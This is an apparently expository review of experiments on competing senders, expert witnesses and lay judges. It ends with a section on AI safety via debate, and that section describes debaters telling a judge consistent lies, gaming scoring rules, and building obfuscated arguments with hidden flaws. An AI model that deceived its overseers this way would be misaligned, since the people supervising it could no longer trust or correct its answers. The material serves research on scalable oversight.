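A later version of the study, *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025), traces the effect to how the experimenters describe the situation. Merely calling it competitive instead of monopolistic made buyers more naive. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks because a safety measure, such as a seat belt, makes them feel protected. They warn that firms could exploit this naivety by making a market look more competitive than it is.

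This may help explain why competition did not make Sheth's receivers more naive. Sheth's instructions called the participants "S Players" and "R Players", which would not have suggested a competitive market. Sheth's receivers also had less to lose from being credulous, since they needed to be sceptical only when a sender was silent, while buyers in the other experiment needed to be sceptical whenever a seller left anything out.

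Buyers can become more careful when something reminds them that evidence may be missing. In another version of Zhang's games, sellers could secretly pay 15 points for five more pieces of evidence, and about a third of them did. The most common choice among those who paid was to show exactly ten pieces, which made them seem to be hiding nothing even though they had left out five. Buyers facing a single seller raised their average discount from 67 to 73 in response, and their average bid was almost exactly right. Buyers choosing among four sellers raised theirs from 14 to 19 and still overbid by 19. *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025) also finds that buyers adapt well when they are unsure how much evidence a seller has.

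Competition among buyers may work differently from competition among sellers. In an auction experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), buyers bid against one another for items, and sellers could stay silent about what the items were worth. Buyers learned to assume the worst when a seller was silent, and sellers came to disclose everything. Zhang notes that strategic bidding makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to better reasoning about silence.

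### Opposed senders who can lie

*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) tests a setting closer to a courtroom, in which two senders know the same fact and want opposite decisions, and can lie but are penalized for it. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and the receiver had to say whether it was positive or negative. The first sender earned 800 points more if she said positive, and the second earned 800 more if she said negative. Each sender could report any number in the range but lost about 8 points for each unit of misstatement, so a lie could raise his earnings only if it was off by less than 96. In the comparison treatment, only the first sender could report. The experiment had 192 subjects.

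| | One sender reports | Both senders report |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 57% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% |
| Spending on misstatements per group, in points | 86 | 182 |

Adding a second sender roughly doubled total spending on lies, and receivers did not earn significantly more. Each sender spent about as much on lying as a lone sender did, but lying got him his way less often. Competition lowered the group's total earnings. Albertazzi and colleagues take this as partial support for Tullock's complaint that adversarial procedure wastes resources.

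When both senders agreed on whether the number was positive or negative, receivers were right 95 percent of the time. When the reports conflicted, receivers were right only 49 percent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. These rates imply that the reports conflicted in nearly half of all rounds.

Averaging the two reports would not have helped receivers, because the average had the right sign in only about 71 percent of rounds, slightly less often than receivers were right. The theoretical example of a claim hearing might suggest a better result, since a second, equally matched liar there cut a naive arbiter's errors from 40 to 13 percent.

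One reason is that receivers who heard a single sender were not very naive. That sender reported the wrong sign in about 39 percent of the cases when doing so helped him. A receiver who always believed the reported sign would have been right about 78 percent of the time, but real receivers were right only 72 percent of the time. Some of their mistakes came from doubting honest reports, and a second self-interested report does little to prevent such mistakes.

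Senders were nevertheless more honest than in the equilibrium where both sides exaggerate unpredictably. In that equilibrium, each sender would misstate the sign 60 percent of the time when it suited him, and receivers would be right only 62 percent of the time. The real senders misstated it in 46 and 41 percent of such cases. Albertazzi and colleagues also show that if lying had been free, the reports would have carried no information in any equilibrium.

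Lying can also spread among sellers who compete to be chosen. In *Trust Me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2023) had sellers tell a buyer whether their product was of high or low quality. Low quality was more likely. Selling a low-quality product earned the seller 21 and the buyer nothing, selling a high-quality one earned each of them 10, and each got 5 if there was no sale. The experimenters charged some sellers for lying or for misleading the buyer, to represent guilt, and some buyers for being misled, to represent disappointment.

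With a single seller, these charges made sellers of bad products more honest, and buyers interpreted their claims correctly. Adding a second seller undid the improvement. Buyers tended to choose whoever claimed high quality, so a seller who admitted his product was bad risked losing the sale. Sellers lied more when they saw a rival lying more, but buyers kept believing claims as much as before. More products were sold, but their quality was worse, and both buyers and sellers earned less.

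Buyers in this experiment, like receivers in Sheth's, failed to adjust to how competition had changed the senders' behavior. The consequences differed because Sheth's senders could respond to competition only by revealing more, whereas the sellers in Agranov and colleagues' experiment could lie. However, Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Casella and colleagues in which competing senders inflated their promises, but receivers allowed for this and mostly acted as they would have without competition.

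Results are also mixed when lying carries no penalty. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two experiments, by Battaglini and colleagues and by Minozzi and Woon, in which receivers made no better decisions with two experts than with one. Both experiments concerned a single quantity, such as how much to spend. In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon, two senders who knew their own preferences but not each other's revealed nearly all their information.

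Two experts can reveal more when a decision has several parts. Battaglini showed in 2002 that if each expert agrees with the receiver about a different part, she can learn the whole truth by relying on each where he has no reason to mislead her. Lai and colleagues found that two experts did convey more than a single expert in such a setting, and Vespa and Wilson observed nearly full revelation in a particularly simple one. In both cases the receiver benefits from agreeing with each expert about part of the decision, and she has to know which part.

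### Opposed senders who choose a test

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) combines directly opposed interests with evidence that nobody can fake, but the senders do not know the truth. They choose tests, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's models, and the receiver sees the tests and their results.

A computer draws a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and the receiver earns money for guessing its colour. The first sender earns 100 if she guesses red. He can choose a perfect test, no test, or a biased test that always gives a red result for a red ball but also gives one for a blue ball 20 percent of the time. The biased test gives a red result in 44 percent of cases, and the ball is then red 68 percent of the time, so she should guess red. If he is the only sender, the biased test earns him 44 on average and the perfect test earns him 30.

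A second sender now earns 100 if the receiver guesses blue. After seeing the first result, he can run a test with the opposite bias, which shows blue for 20 percent of red balls. If the first result is red and the second is blue, the ball is red only 30 percent of the time, so the receiver should guess blue. The first sender then wins only when the ball is red and the second result is also red, which happens 24 percent of the time. He would do better to run the perfect test and earn 30 on average, because the second sender could not then change the receiver's guess.

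Competition gave receivers significantly more information, and they earned more. But the first sender still chose the biased test more often than any other, and most of the extra information came from the second sender's tests. The biased test was less risky for the first sender than in theory, because his opponent did not always choose the best reply and receivers did not always follow the evidence correctly. It earned him as much as the perfect test. Wu and Ye therefore found that opposition helped receivers even when participants made mistakes, but the result fell well short of full revelation.

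### The experiment that would test the theorem

The table compares the five main experiments. "Honesty" in the fourth column applies where senders could lie.

| Experiment | What each sender wants | Could senders lie? | Disclosure or honesty with competition | Receivers' scepticism with competition | Receivers' results with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheth | To be chosen | No | More disclosure | About the same | Higher earnings |
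| Penczynski and colleagues, including the 2018 version | To be chosen | No, but they could select evidence | More disclosure | Much lower | Little change in earnings |
| Albertazzi and colleagues | The opposite decision from his rival | Yes, at a cost | Fewer truthful reports | Near-random choices when reports conflicted | About the same accuracy |
| Agranov and colleagues | To be chosen | Yes, at a cost to some | More lying | Too low for the extra lying | Lower earnings |
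| Wu and Ye | The opposite decision from his rival | No | More information | Not needed, since the receiver saw every test and result | Higher earnings |

None of these experiments has two opposed senders who both know the truth, can prove it and cannot lie. Block and colleagues studied opposed parties who did not know the same facts. A small change to Sheth's game would be enough to test the missing case. Both senders would see the same number, and each could reveal it or stay silent. One would earn more when the receiver guessed high, and the other when she guessed low.

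If the receiver guessed 2.5 after silence, the first sender would gain by revealing a 3, 4 or 5, and the second by revealing a 1 or 2. Her final guess should therefore always be right, and the same should hold if she guessed 1 or 4 after silence. The experimenter could first test this without relying on her reasoning, by replacing her with a computer that made the same announced guess whenever both senders stayed silent. Human receivers could then play the role, to show whether the presence of an opposing sender made them more careless and whether any carelessness mattered. Another treatment, in which both senders wanted a high guess, would separate the effect of opposition from the effect of having two senders.

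Such an experiment could still find errors, because people do not always disclose information when doing so would benefit them. Sheth asked senders what they thought receivers would guess if the sender disclosed nothing. Lone senders revealed only 79 percent of the numbers that were higher than the guess they expected in the first ten rounds, and 88 percent in the last ten. If opposed senders were equally reliable, the receiver would miss roughly one number in five at first and one in eight by the end, compared with the about two in five that lone senders hid in Sheth's experiment.

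## How lay judges handle conflicting claims

Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends on the decision maker recognising proof when she sees it. A receiver who sees the number 3 in one of these games knows what it means, but a juror who hears two scientists disagree about a study of rats may not know which of them to believe.

Suppose the plaintiff and the defendant each bring an engineer's report on the damages, and the arbiter cannot tell a sound report from a worthless one. If she heard only the plaintiff, he would bring a report estimating the damages at 100, and she would award 50 too much on average. With both parties present, she sees one estimate of 100 and another of 0, awards 50, and is wrong by 25 on average. Hearing the defendant too halves her error, but she would have done just as well by awarding 50 without a hearing. To do better, she must be able to tell which report is more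 reliable.

### Two experts and a mathematics problem

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested how well people choose between experts who disagree. The 324 subjects, all taking undergraduate classes, had 60 seconds to answer each two-choice problem from the SAT, an American university admissions test. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. The other subjects first heard from two "experts", fellow subjects who had seen the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for each subject who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who didn't. The other expert's payments were the reverse.

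Subjects knew that only one of the two experts was on their side, but not which one. Similarly, a juror knows which party hired each expert but not which party deserves to win.

In the basic version, each expert said only "a" or "b" and could lie freely. In other versions, the experts were penalized for lying, or the experimenters checked their statements and replaced false ones with the correct answer. In another, the experts gave reasons and replied to each other, with up to three turns each, and subjects read the transcript, much like the judge in an AI debate.

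The table gives the estimated gain over the control group. These estimates imply that the control group answered about 39 percent of problems correctly, counting blank answers as wrong.

| What subjects heard | Gain, in percentage points | Implied share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' bare statements, not both true | 14 (not significant) | 53% |
| Statements with a $1 penalty for lying | 51 | 90% |
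| Statements with a $15 penalty for lying | 56 | 95% |
| Statements with a 50% chance of verification | 23 | 62% |
| The same, with a $1 penalty if caught lying | 46 | 85% |
| Statements with certain verification | 54 | 93% |
| Experts' statements and reasons | 44 | 83% |

Across all rounds with bare statements, subjects gave significantly more correct answers than the control group but did not earn significantly more. Hearing the experts probably led some of them to answer problems they would otherwise have left blank, and they got some of those wrong.

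The $15 penalty made lying unprofitable, because an expert who fooled all eleven subjects in a typical session would gain only $5.50. The $1 penalty was nearly as effective, even though it was small enough that lying could still be profitable. Lying is least attractive on easy problems, where most subjects will find the answer themselves and the liar pays the penalty for little gain.

Certain verification comes closest to the decisive proof that Milgrom and Roberts assume. Every subject heard the correct answer twice and knew that the experimenters had checked it. About 7 percent of answers were still wrong or blank, even though the proof took no skill to understand. In conversations afterward, subjects who had behaved oddly said they were bored, had made a mistake, or wanted to see what would happen.

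### Trusting experts who agree

Without penalties or verification, subjects did well mainly when both experts told the truth. In those rounds, subjects were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than in other rounds under the same conditions. Boudreau and McCubbins infer that subjects followed a rule of thumb of believing the experts when both gave the same answer.

The rule works as long as the friendly expert tells the truth, because the experts can then agree only on the correct answer. Both experts lied about the same problem only twice in the basic version. But the rule depends on the hostile expert making a mistake. If he understands how subjects reason, he will always contradict the friendly expert, and subjects will have no agreement to rely on. When the experts had to give reasons, the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so they never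 agreed.

Subjects did much better when the experts gave reasons than when they made bare statements, even though the experts were no more honest. The improvement must therefore have come from the subjects' ability to judge the reasons. A subject who could not solve a problem might still spot a mistake in someone else's solution.

### When the problem is too hard

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found limits to that ability by dividing the same data by subjects' skill and problem difficulty. Subjects counted as sophisticated if they scored at least 680 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics test, and problems counted as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved them. The table gives estimated earnings in cents per problem. A few estimates slightly exceed the actual maximum of 50 because they come from a statistical model.

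| What subjects heard | Unsophisticated subjects | Sophisticated subjects | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Bare statements | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| 50% chance of verification | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Certain verification | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Reasons, free to give | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
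| Reasons, $1 each to give | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Bare statements did not help unsophisticated subjects, who earned 7 cents with them and 9 cents without. Penalties, verification and reasons all raised their earnings considerably. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that each of these closed the gap between unsophisticated and sophisticated subjects, by which they mean that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is convincing for penalties but less so for reasons, because when giving a reason cost $1, sophisticated subjects still earned 11 cents more, almost the same as the 12-cent gap with bare statements.

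The gap between easy and hard problems was more persistent. It remained significant with penalties of $5 and $15, but not with $1. Subjects earned more on hard problems when the penalty was $15, so the lack of a significant gap at $1 does not mean that the smaller penalty worked better.

Reasons helped a great deal on easy problems, but on hard ones subjects earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 with bare statements. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. Subjects did even worse with a 50 percent chance of verification, losing 9 cents per hard problem, perhaps because they trusted statements that nobody had checked.

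Exchanging arguments helped subjects least on hard problems, where they most needed help. Penalties and guaranteed verification helped on hard problems too, because subjects could then trust the experts' statements without understanding the mathematics.

### Hearing one side and knowing it

A second advocate can also help by reminding the decision maker that another side exists. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore that had him arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students then read one side's arguments and others read both. All predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, would favour the plaintiff.

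Brenner and colleagues made it easy for students to allow for the side they had not read. They repeatedly told students that the jurors had seen more than the students had, and the arguments contained no facts beyond those in the summary. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for him, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both.

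The gap grew from about 3 votes to about 5 when actors delivered longer arguments on video. Students who had heard one side were slightly more confident than those who had heard both, as measured by the range of votes they thought likely, but their predictions were no more accurate. One story is more coherent than two conflicting ones, so hearing only one side can make people more confident even when their judgment is worse.

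In the last experiment, every student read one side of each case. Half of them were first asked whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. This cut the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. Like Enke's subjects with the missing clues, they had been forgetting to think about the other side more than dismissing it.

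A judge cannot make this mistake when an opponent speaks up, but she can avoid much of it without an opponent by asking herself the same question. The experiments do not show that hearing both sides leads to better verdicts, because the students were predicting other people's votes and the disputes had no agreed right answer.

### Splitting the difference

A judge who can't choose between two sides may settle on something in the middle, as Block and Parker's decision makers tended to do in the adversarial procedure. This compromise penalises an honest party whose opponent exaggerates.

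News reports can encourage the same mistake. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe false balance, in which journalists present science deniers and advocates of the scientific consensus as evenly matched. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that about 97 percent of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public puts the figure between 57 and 67 percent. One reason may be the prominence of dissenters who seem to be experts but rarely are. Many of the 105 people listed as signing the Leipzig Declaration, a 1995 statement against the consensus, worked in unrelated fields, and 12 of them denied having signed it.

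Balanced coverage could contribute to this gap, though it may not be the only cause. If 97 of 100 scientists agree and a programme invites one guest from each side, viewers learn what each side thinks but not how many scientists hold each view. Those numbers may be the best evidence available to someone who can't judge the arguments.

The problem has continued in recent coverage. The medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises reports on a September 2025 announcement for presenting the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid "sides".

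Readers discount some weak dissenters. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) describe three experiments in which 320 people read short news articles about real findings. In every article, a second person called the finding debatable. Readers believed the finding more, and trusted the scientist behind it more, when the dissenter worked in a different field. But outside the student sample, a dissenter's vested interest, such as a job at a company that made weight-loss pills, made little difference. Because every article included a dissenter, the experiments cannot show how much the disagreement itself reduced belief or trust.

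A stronger opponent could correct much of this error by citing a survey of the field or pointing out that the other side's experts work on something else. Such facts are easier to check than the science. Schmid and colleagues say journalists can instead invite more speakers from the side with more evidence, or warn the audience about false balance beforehand.

### Distrusting both sides

Conflict between experts can also lead people to dismiss them all. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity (telling good evidence from bad) from general scepticism (believing all of it less). Much of the early work concerned experts who testified about the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review in which such testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, but more sensitive in only 2 of the 8 studies that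 could test for sensitivity.

American law relies on opposing experts to do better than this. In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about scientific evidence, the Supreme Court said that cross-examination and contrary evidence would protect jurors from any bad science that a judge let through. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reviews experiments that test this. In one, by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on research of varying quality. When a prosecution expert also testified, jurors doubted both experts and convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. It made no difference whether the prosecution expert addressed the research methods. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005) reports the same general scepticism in three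 studies that used other materials.

This kind of distrust hurts the side that needs its expert to be believed, which in Levett and Kovera's experiment was the defence. A party with a weak case may therefore gain by hiring an expert just to create doubt.

Mitchell and Garrett's *Battling to a draw* (2021) used a mock trial with 1,716 adults to test whether a defence expert could counter fingerprint evidence. A 2025 summary of the same title by CSAFE, a forensic research centre, gives the share who voted to convict.

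| Fingerprint evidence | Votes to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert explains that the method can go wrong | 58% |
| Defence expert says the print is too poor to compare | 38% |
| Defence expert says the print is not the defendant's | 32% |

The last defence expert offered evidence of innocence, yet jurors convicted somewhat more often than when they heard no fingerprint evidence. On average, the two experts' testimony nearly cancelled out. The experiment did not establish which expert was right, so the jurors were not necessarily mistaken. But specific evidence about the print affected their verdicts far more than a general warning about the method.

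A clearer explanation has helped jurors, but a more forceful attack would not cure general distrust and might deepen it. In an experiment by Jones and Kovera, described by the Association for Psychological Science, jurors distinguished good research from bad after the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain a study's flaws and why they undermined its conclusions. Cross-examination has helped jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable.

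The opponent also has to notice the flaw. When researchers showed lawyers an expert's planned testimony, 95 percent said they would try to exclude it, and the quality of the research behind it made no difference. The lawyers rarely planned to ask about problems with the study's design.

### Following the speaker instead of the evidence

Jurors who can't judge the evidence may judge the person presenting it. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, an arrogant expert with good evidence fared about as well as a likeable expert with poor evidence. Arrogance made experts less persuasive than a neutral transcript, but warmth and modesty gave them no advantage over it. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) found that how much an expert knew had little practical effect on mock jurors' decisions. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), moderately confident experts seemed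 the most credible.

An opponent who avoids arrogance and matches the other side's manner removes a distraction, but the judge still needs a reason to prefer the better evidence. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested whether cross-examination could provide that reason. In a mock trial, 32 juries of six students each considered whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. One expert relied on a sound study of rats. The other relied on a study that had no control group, gave the rats the chemical in an unrealistic way, and had not been peer reviewed.

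Every jury heard lawyers question both experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying, which were similar for the two. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case.

| What the lawyers attacked | Sound expert, before and after | Flawed expert, before and after |
|---|---|---|
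| Credentials and fees only | 4.64, 4.76 | 4.88, 4.36 |
| Credentials, fees and the flaws in the study | 4.52, 5.07 | 4.45, 3.52 |

After discussing the case, jurors who had heard about the flaws trusted the sound expert more and the flawed one less, rather than distrusting both. Among jurors who had not heard about the flaws, those who disliked effortful thinking tended to become less accurate during discussion, although this result was only marginally significant.

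A stronger opponent can therefore draw attention back to the evidence but cannot guarantee the right decision. Across both conditions, 19 of the 32 juries either sided with the flawed expert or failed to agree. The better argument also did not always win on its merits. Juries were more likely to reach the verdict that the sound study supported when the jurors who already favoured that verdict spent more of their time on the experts' credentials and fees, which did not indicate whose study was better.

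## What AI debate borrows from the disclosure results

When an AI system's work is too complicated for the people training it to check, they are in a similar position to jurors. A common training method rewards a system for answers that human raters approve of, so raters who overlook a flaw reward it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second AI system that is rewarded for pointing out such flaws to the rater.

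In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave her the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss. The systems improve by playing many debates against each other, as programs have learned to play Go. An amateur who cannot tell whether a professional's move was good can still see who won the game. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will become the winning strategy, so that a trained system gives true answers even without a debate. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

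### Narrowing a dispute to one number

One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but one system, the proposer, claims seven. It must repeatedly split its claim in half, and the other system, the challenger, chooses which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's claim | How the proposer splits it | What the challenger disputes |
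|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the challenger wins. She only had to check that each pair of halves added up and then look at one number, not count the primes. Splitting a false total always leaves at least one false half for the challenger to attack, but a proposer that gives the right total leaves none. A debate over the first million numbers would need only about 20 splits.

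*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical case. One system writes a large program, and the other claims that a certain function gives a wrong result. The dispute narrows to one step, then to a library that step relies on, and finally to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

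### Comparing the premises

The argument that a defendant can protect a naive arbiter rests on six premises. AI debate meets some of them by design and others only in favourable cases.

| Premise | What debate supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | One debater wins only if the other loses | Both may gain by agreeing if the reward allows it |
| Informed advocates | Copies of one model have the same knowledge and skill | They can share a mistake, or know that a flaw exists but not where it is |
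| Available proof | A dispute may narrow to a point that the judge can check | Some disputes never reach such a point |
| Negligible cost | Making a statement costs a debater almost nothing | The number of statements is limited, and finding a flaw may take far more computing than hiding one |
| No faking | Debaters can point to documents or test results that the judge can verify | An argument can be plausible and false |
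| A judge who understands the proof and acts on it | The final question can be very simple | She may misjudge it, or overlook that something is missing |

Debate creates opposition more reliably than most markets do. Neither contractor bidding for the unnecessary bridge could gain by advising against it. A debater is rewarded for winning, whatever its answer, so it could argue against the bridge. Both debaters can also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But the contest must stay strictly competitive. Irving and colleagues warn that if the judge rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, they could earn rewards by telling her consistent lies.

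A simple prize for winning can also distort what debaters claim. Suppose an event has a 98 percent chance of happening, and the prize goes to the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that a debater who claims 99.99 percent will beat an honest one 98 times in 100. They propose scoring debaters by a rule that severely punishes confident mistakes.

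*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) provides the closest formal link to disclosure theory. In its model, the debaters know everything relevant and take turns revealing individual facts. They tell the truth because the judge could check any fact and punish a lie. The judge draws correct conclusions from each fact but ignores that the debaters may have chosen their facts strategically, so she is naive in the same sense as the arbiter. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, the true answer wins, because either debater can settle the question alone.

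This result can fail if the honest debater is even one turn short. Suppose a claim is true if and only if four documents are all genuine, and each debater can present three. The judge thinks each document is as likely as not to be genuine. If the honest debater presents three genuine documents and its opponent brings up irrelevant facts, the judge will give the true claim a 50 percent chance. If she had started by giving each document a 1 percent chance of being genuine, she would give the claim 1 percent. A dishonest debater can make the shortage worse by raising objections that each take the honest one a turn to answer.

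Kovařík and Carey find better results when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as with the pros and cons of a car. Each debater presents its strongest points, and the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides left out. If the unused evidence on each side is equally strong, the omissions cancel, much as they did in the dispute over roof tiles. If one side left out two points that would each have doubled the odds in its favour, and the other left out only one such point, the judge's odds for the first side are half what they should be.

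### When both debaters are wrong

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is much stronger than the other. This helps against deliberate lies, because one copy generally knows what the other knows. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which would make a lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

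Copies are much less useful against honest mistakes. Suppose both copies learned from an outdated price list that a new roof costs 40, when it now costs 60. Both answer 40, so neither objects, and the judge has no reason to doubt them. Agreement between experts was a good sign in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, but both experts had seen the right answer. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and an independent checker catches nine errors in ten, 1 percent of the model's answers contain an uncaught error. If the checker is a copy with the same blind spots, the figure could stay at 10 percent.

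Using different models may reduce this risk. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a study of round-table discussions in which using several different models brought the largest gain, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. But different models may differ in skill, and Kovařík and Carey expect a stronger debater to win some debates in which its opponent has the better case.

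### Whether arguments count as evidence

Kovařík and Carey's debaters reveal facts, while those in the original proposal mostly make arguments. On one view the difference is small, because a good argument leads the judge to a fact. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players, but not the judge, can see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The players may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If the honest player says that a pixel is part of the cat's green eye, the opponent could win by revealing a pixel of another colour. If the opponent declines, it has in effect conceded the point. Similarly, *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies debates in which the true state of the world restricts what each side can do, and connects them to AI debate.

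On the other view, the comparison with disclosure fails because arguments are not verifiable evidence. Anyone can write a plausible argument for a false conclusion, and the judge may prefer it, just as the court in Froeb and colleagues' model sometimes preferred the less likely explanation. Irving and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

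The objection is strongest for questions that can't be reduced to something the judge can check, such as which of two policies is fairer. For other questions, debate resembles the version of the damages case in which the plaintiff had no proof. The arbiter could still believe any claim the defendant did not disprove, provided that the defendant could disprove every exaggeration and that a disproved claim earned the plaintiff nothing.

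Debate needs the same two conditions. Irving and colleagues meet the second by telling the judge that a debater loses if even one flaw is exposed, however many other arguments that debater has made. They worry that a judge may still be tempted to believe the liar's other points if they are emotionally convincing.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The first condition can fail when both debaters know that a claim is false but neither knows which step in the argument for it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument, with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

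One of their simpler illustrations involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A computer can quickly confirm that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose the proposer claims that RSA-2048 has none, then splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below a certain point and that there are none above it. At least one must be false. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger could identify the false claim by counting the primes in each half. Here, a challenger that could reliably identify the false claim could factor the number. The challenger has to guess instead, and guess again at each further split.

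A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument, but the physics arguments had no obvious warning signs. In the general method Barnes and Christiano describe, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim supports its answer, and repeats the process. If ten such sub-claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, yet each looks reasonable by itself.

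Suppose the result is a 1,000-step argument with one false step. The judge would have to check 950 randomly chosen steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The honest debater can tell her only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest debater would say about a sound argument of the same length. If she accepts long arguments that nobody has refuted, liars can win, but if she rejects them, honest debaters with complicated arguments lose.

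This is a severe form of missing proof. In the damages dispute, records were missing by accident. A dishonest debater can choose an argument that its opponent cannot refute, so proof is missing exactly when the judge needs it. A plaintiff could do something similar by handing over a warehouse full of papers. The defendant may be sure they include a low repair bill and still fail to find it before the hearing.

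Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match a full examination of the argument.

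### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making the proposer write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger disputes one step. The judge checks only that step, and the proposer wins if it is sound.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear flaws, and analyse the rest. When the proposer drops a study, it states the probability that a person would agree the study is flawed, say 75 percent. If the challenger disputes this, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and the proposer wins if the share who agree that it is flawed is close enough to 75 percent.

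Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, so the challenger can go through the written steps and find one that the judge would reject. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small errors in the probabilities of these judgements cannot add up to a large error in the answer. The honest side needs little more computing than working through the problem once, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

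The drawback is length. A model may reach an answer quickly with rules of thumb learned from an enormous amount of data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version with only human-checkable steps could be about as long as the training data. If the proposer instead writes a short version and expands only the steps the challenger questions, obfuscated arguments become possible again.

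The judge must be right about the step she checks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if she is consistently wrong about some kinds of questions. After training, their system runs without a judge and accepts the proposer's answer unless the challenger objects. The challenger's silence is reassuring only if the challenger would have detected a flaw, so the system would accept an error that both models share.

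### Estimating instead of searching

The prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps debates short and gives the challenger an easier job. The proposer, called the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The challenger, called the estimator, only has to state how likely each sub-claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover picks one sub-claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. A human judge answers the question that remains.

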